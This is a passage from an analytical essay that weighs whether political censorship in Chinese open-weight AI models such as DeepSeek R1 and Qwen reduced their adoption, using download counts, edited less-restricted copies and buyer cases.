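The Hugging Face figures come from DeepSeek's and Perplexity's pages there and may be from different months. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, and its website counts downloads of each model.

R1 had advantages unrelated to censorship, so its lead of 100 to one doesn't mean that users prefer censorship. It had several weeks of worldwide publicity before Perplexity released its version, and by then many developers had already installed R1. DeepSeek then replaced R1 with R1-0528 in May 2025, while Perplexity's page shows no update after February. The Ollama totals also favour R1 because DeepSeek's family starts at 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for almost any laptop, while Perplexity's starts at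 70 billion.

Hosting can skew the download count in either direction. People who used R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service never downloaded it, but none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the 70-billion-parameter version, so anyone who wanted it needed suitable hardware. The official count also leaves out copies of the full model that others repackaged. One compressed copy, Unsloth's *r1 1776 GGUF*, had 18,830 downloads in a month. R1 also has repackaged copies.

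Between the two Ollama counts, R1 1776's total grew by 157% and R1's by only 14%, but this is weak evidence of a shift towards the unrestricted version because some of DeepSeek's oldest models grew even faster. DeepSeek LLM, for example, went from 237,400 downloads in Ollama's December list to 1.1 million. Automated downloads probably explain much of this growth. R1 1776's own Ollama page later showed 405,500 downloads, only about 4,000 more than the second count.

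Lack of publicity is a less convincing explanation for R1 1776's low numbers. On Hugging Face, R1 had fewer than six times as many likes as R1 1776 (12,900 to 2,280), but 100 times as many downloads. Likes accumulate over a model's lifetime, and downloads of R1 1776 were higher at first, with Perplexity's page showing 57,030 in one month of early 2025. Even so, it seems that many people heard about the modified version and approved of it, but few kept using it.

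The counts can't show how many of R1's users disliked the restrictions. If half of them would have preferred an unrestricted version, but only one in 50 of those had heard of R1 1776 and could easily run it, 1% of users would adopt it. The result would be the same if everyone knew about it and could easily run it, but only one user in 100 wanted it.

The two versions may also differ less in practice than Perplexity's scores suggest. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version in English, so an English-speaking user had little reason to replace it. *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit*, published by the China Media Project's Lingua Sinica, reports that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models repeat official claims about Taiwan, so a user who wanted to avoid such claims might not have been satisfied with either version.

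The main limitation of comparing demand for R1 and R1 1776 is that it covers only people who were willing to use some version of R1. A newspaper that rejected R1 because of its answers about Tiananmen Square and bought access to GPT instead wouldn't be counted for either model. The low demand for R1 1776 is good evidence that most people who downloaded R1 didn't mind the restrictions enough to switch, but it is little help in estimating how many users DeepSeek lost altogether.

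### Edited versions of Qwen

No modified version of Qwen is as well known as R1 1776, but many developers publish copies edited to refuse less. One of them, an account called huihui_ai, has done this for dozens of models from several countries, which allows a rough test. If political restrictions create much of the demand for edited copies, the demand should be highest for the most politically restricted models. The table compares the account's download totals with Ollama's totals for the originals, both from around the middle of 2026:

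| Model | Country | Original | Edited version | Edited as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | South Korea | 498,200 | 44,100 | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | China | 1.2 million | 52,100 | 4.3% |
| QwQ | China | 2.2 million | 70,500 | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 9.3 million | 135,600 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | 3.8 million | 31,800 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 85 million | 672,800 | 0.8% |
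| Qwen3 | China | 28.5 million | 175,300 | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | United States | 9.5 million | 37,800 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | United States | 36.5 million | 79,300 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 29.5 million | 39,400 | 0.1% |

The Chinese models mostly have higher shares than the American ones, which could reflect some demand for versions without political restrictions. But the shares don't consistently rise with the severity of those restrictions. EXAONE has the highest share, though its developer, South Korea's LG, has no reason to follow Chinese content rules. QwQ refused almost none of Naseh and colleagues' questions when they ran it locally, yet its share is five times that of the broadly censored Qwen3.

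People have many reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as writing violent fiction or testing the security of a network. The same account offers an edited version of R1 1776, which already lacked political restrictions, and that version has had fewer than 1,000 downloads. Because of these other motives, the figures give only a loose upper limit on political demand for this account's copies, and the limit is low for the most popular models. Other accounts also publish edited copies, so total demand is higher than the table shows.

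### Developers, consumers and technical uses

A political restriction should reduce adoption most among users who ask about politics, and least among those doing technical work. Coding models offer a small test of this. For Qwen3-Coder, huihui_ai's edited version had 10,400 downloads, or 0.2% of the original's 5.3 million, compared with 0.6% for the general Qwen3. We would expect a lower share for the coding model if programmers rarely run into the restrictions. But in the previous generation, the shares for the coding and general models were almost equal, at about 0.1% each. Programmers also have less reason than other users to want a model that writes violent fiction, so even the difference for Qwen3 may be unrelated to politics.

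The East Asia Forum article describes a similar divide between types of user. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, developers often adopt Chinese open models because they perform comparably and cost less, but most large enterprises buy from American providers or through American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are much less common. Consumers outside China overwhelmingly use American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026.

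This divide is consistent with a stability tax but would probably exist without one. American companies also offer free chatbots, so DeepSeek's low price is a bigger draw for developers who pay by the token than for consumers. Large enterprises often have contracts with a cloud provider and worry about where their data goes. The app's decline is especially weak evidence, because the app censored answers from the start, when it was most popular. The restrictions could still have contributed to the decline if users discovered them gradually, or if they became stricter in languages many users write in.

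Large open-weight models allow a comparison that doesn't depend on consumer habits. On the measure that adjusts downloads for size and age, DeepSeek's V3.2 did far worse than OpenAI's and Nvidia's large models. Political restrictions may have put people off, but if they were the main cause, one would expect GLM 4.7 to have done better, since its developer, Z.ai, has made some of the most politically open Chinese models. Lambert and Brand report that GLM 4.7 also did poorly for its size. General distrust of Chinese companies or a preference for American brands would explain both results.

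Dunivin's collection of research papers could provide a clearer test because it covers many fields, and a political scientist is far more likely than a chemist to encounter a refusal about Taiwan. If Qwen's share of papers outside China were much lower in political science than in chemistry, while Llama's share was about the same in both, the restrictions would be the most likely reason.

### Buyers who weigh political content

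Perplexity is the clearest case of a company that minded the restrictions. It explains on R1 1776's Ollama page that it could not use R1's reasoning abilities without first dealing with the model's "bias and censorship". In its example, a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's stock price, and R1 repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and declined to comment on the stock market. After retraining, the model discussed Nvidia's dependence on Taiwanese chip factories, a possible market sell-off and Chinese retaliation against American companies. This answer may not be right, but an investor could at least check it, which is probably the point of Perplexity's example.

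Perplexity spent money retraining R1, a very large model, to remove its restrictions, which is direct evidence that the restrictions had a cost. But Perplexity's search engine receives political questions every day, and releasing the retrained model brought the company publicity. The restrictions also didn't stop Perplexity from adopting R1. Because the weights were open, it could remove the restrictions instead of choosing another model.

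In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Cyril Gorlla, who heads the San Francisco company CTGT, says that firms in finance and other regulated industries hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because inherited censorship could skew the output. He wonders how such a model would describe risk in China's property sector.

Gorlla sells custom models to these companies, so he knows their worries but also benefits from addressing them. CTGT's research found that a model distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash answered a question about Uyghur detention to which DeepSeek's model had responded with a denial. Yet Semafor reports that CTGT doesn't use Chinese models at all in the products it ships to customers. If buyers still avoid a model after its restrictions are removed, they are reacting to its origin or to other risks, such as hidden backdoors.

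In a rarer case, the e-reader company Boox dropped its Chinese assistant after a backlash over the assistant's political answers. Boox customers could ask the assistant anything, while Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant mostly handles bookings.

Government bans are weaker evidence for a stability tax than the East Asia Forum article implies, since Australia and Taiwan acted mainly for security reasons. Free Malaysia Today's *Regulations essential for foreign AI like China's DeepSeek, says expert* (2026) also attributes bans in South Korea, Germany and the Czech Republic to data security. Those governments would presumably have had the same concerns even if the DeepSeek app had discussed Tiananmen Square freely. Taiwan is a partial exception, because its National Security Bureau has also criticised ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie Bot for biased content and censorship.

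Malaysia's government noticed the problem but remained interested in DeepSeek. In February 2025, its digital minister said the country was seriously considering the model and studying how to adapt it for local use. A Malaysian security expert later warned that the model's biases could affect policymaking, education and elections, but Free Malaysia Today reports that he considered an outright ban unwise and wanted rules and regular checks instead.

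These cases suggest that the restrictions made the models less attractive to some buyers, mainly those whose customers ask open-ended questions or need analysis of China, but they don't show that the effect was large. Interviews with companies that considered Qwen and rejected it would be more informative than download counts, particularly if the companies ranked political content against data security, quality and legal risk.

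### Compliance and the Chinese market

The argument that restrictions helped indirectly is the hardest to test, because it concerns models that nobody built. Comparing R1 with R1 1776 can't test it, since DeepSeek had already paid for the training behind both. In the growth formula, the Chinese market would raise *q*, the quality or cheapness of the model, so a comparison of two models with the same *q* would not show this effect.

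Parts of the argument are well supported. The legal requirement is clear, and according to the China Media Project, the standard's test questions must cover every language the service supports. A company whose Chinese service accepts English therefore has a reason to restrict its English answers too.

State support has probably not been decisive. *Full Stack* (2025), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, a national network for sharing computing power, and state-backed laboratories in several cities. It concludes that this support has made the industry more competitive, but that private companies' innovation has driven most of the growth. Alibaba and ByteDance alone have invested tens of billions of dollars. Their money comes largely from businesses in China, which depend on good relations with the authorities, so complying with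 the restrictions may matter more for protecting those businesses than for obtaining subsidies.

Developers also need Beijing to tolerate their open releases. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article about October's draft export controls, Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't stopping the releases now but is making clear that it can. This fits Webster's suggestion that officials accept open models partly because the weights contain some political discipline. But the draft's conditions concern computing power, size and ranking, so a model that recited every official position would need a licence just as an unrestricted one would. Officials could still consider its politics when deciding whether to grant the licence.

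The strongest evidence against this account is Z.ai, which serves the same market under the same rules but makes models that are much more open in English. Access to the Chinese market may therefore explain why developers restrict their models at all, but not why DeepSeek's exported weights are so much more restricted in English than Z.ai's.
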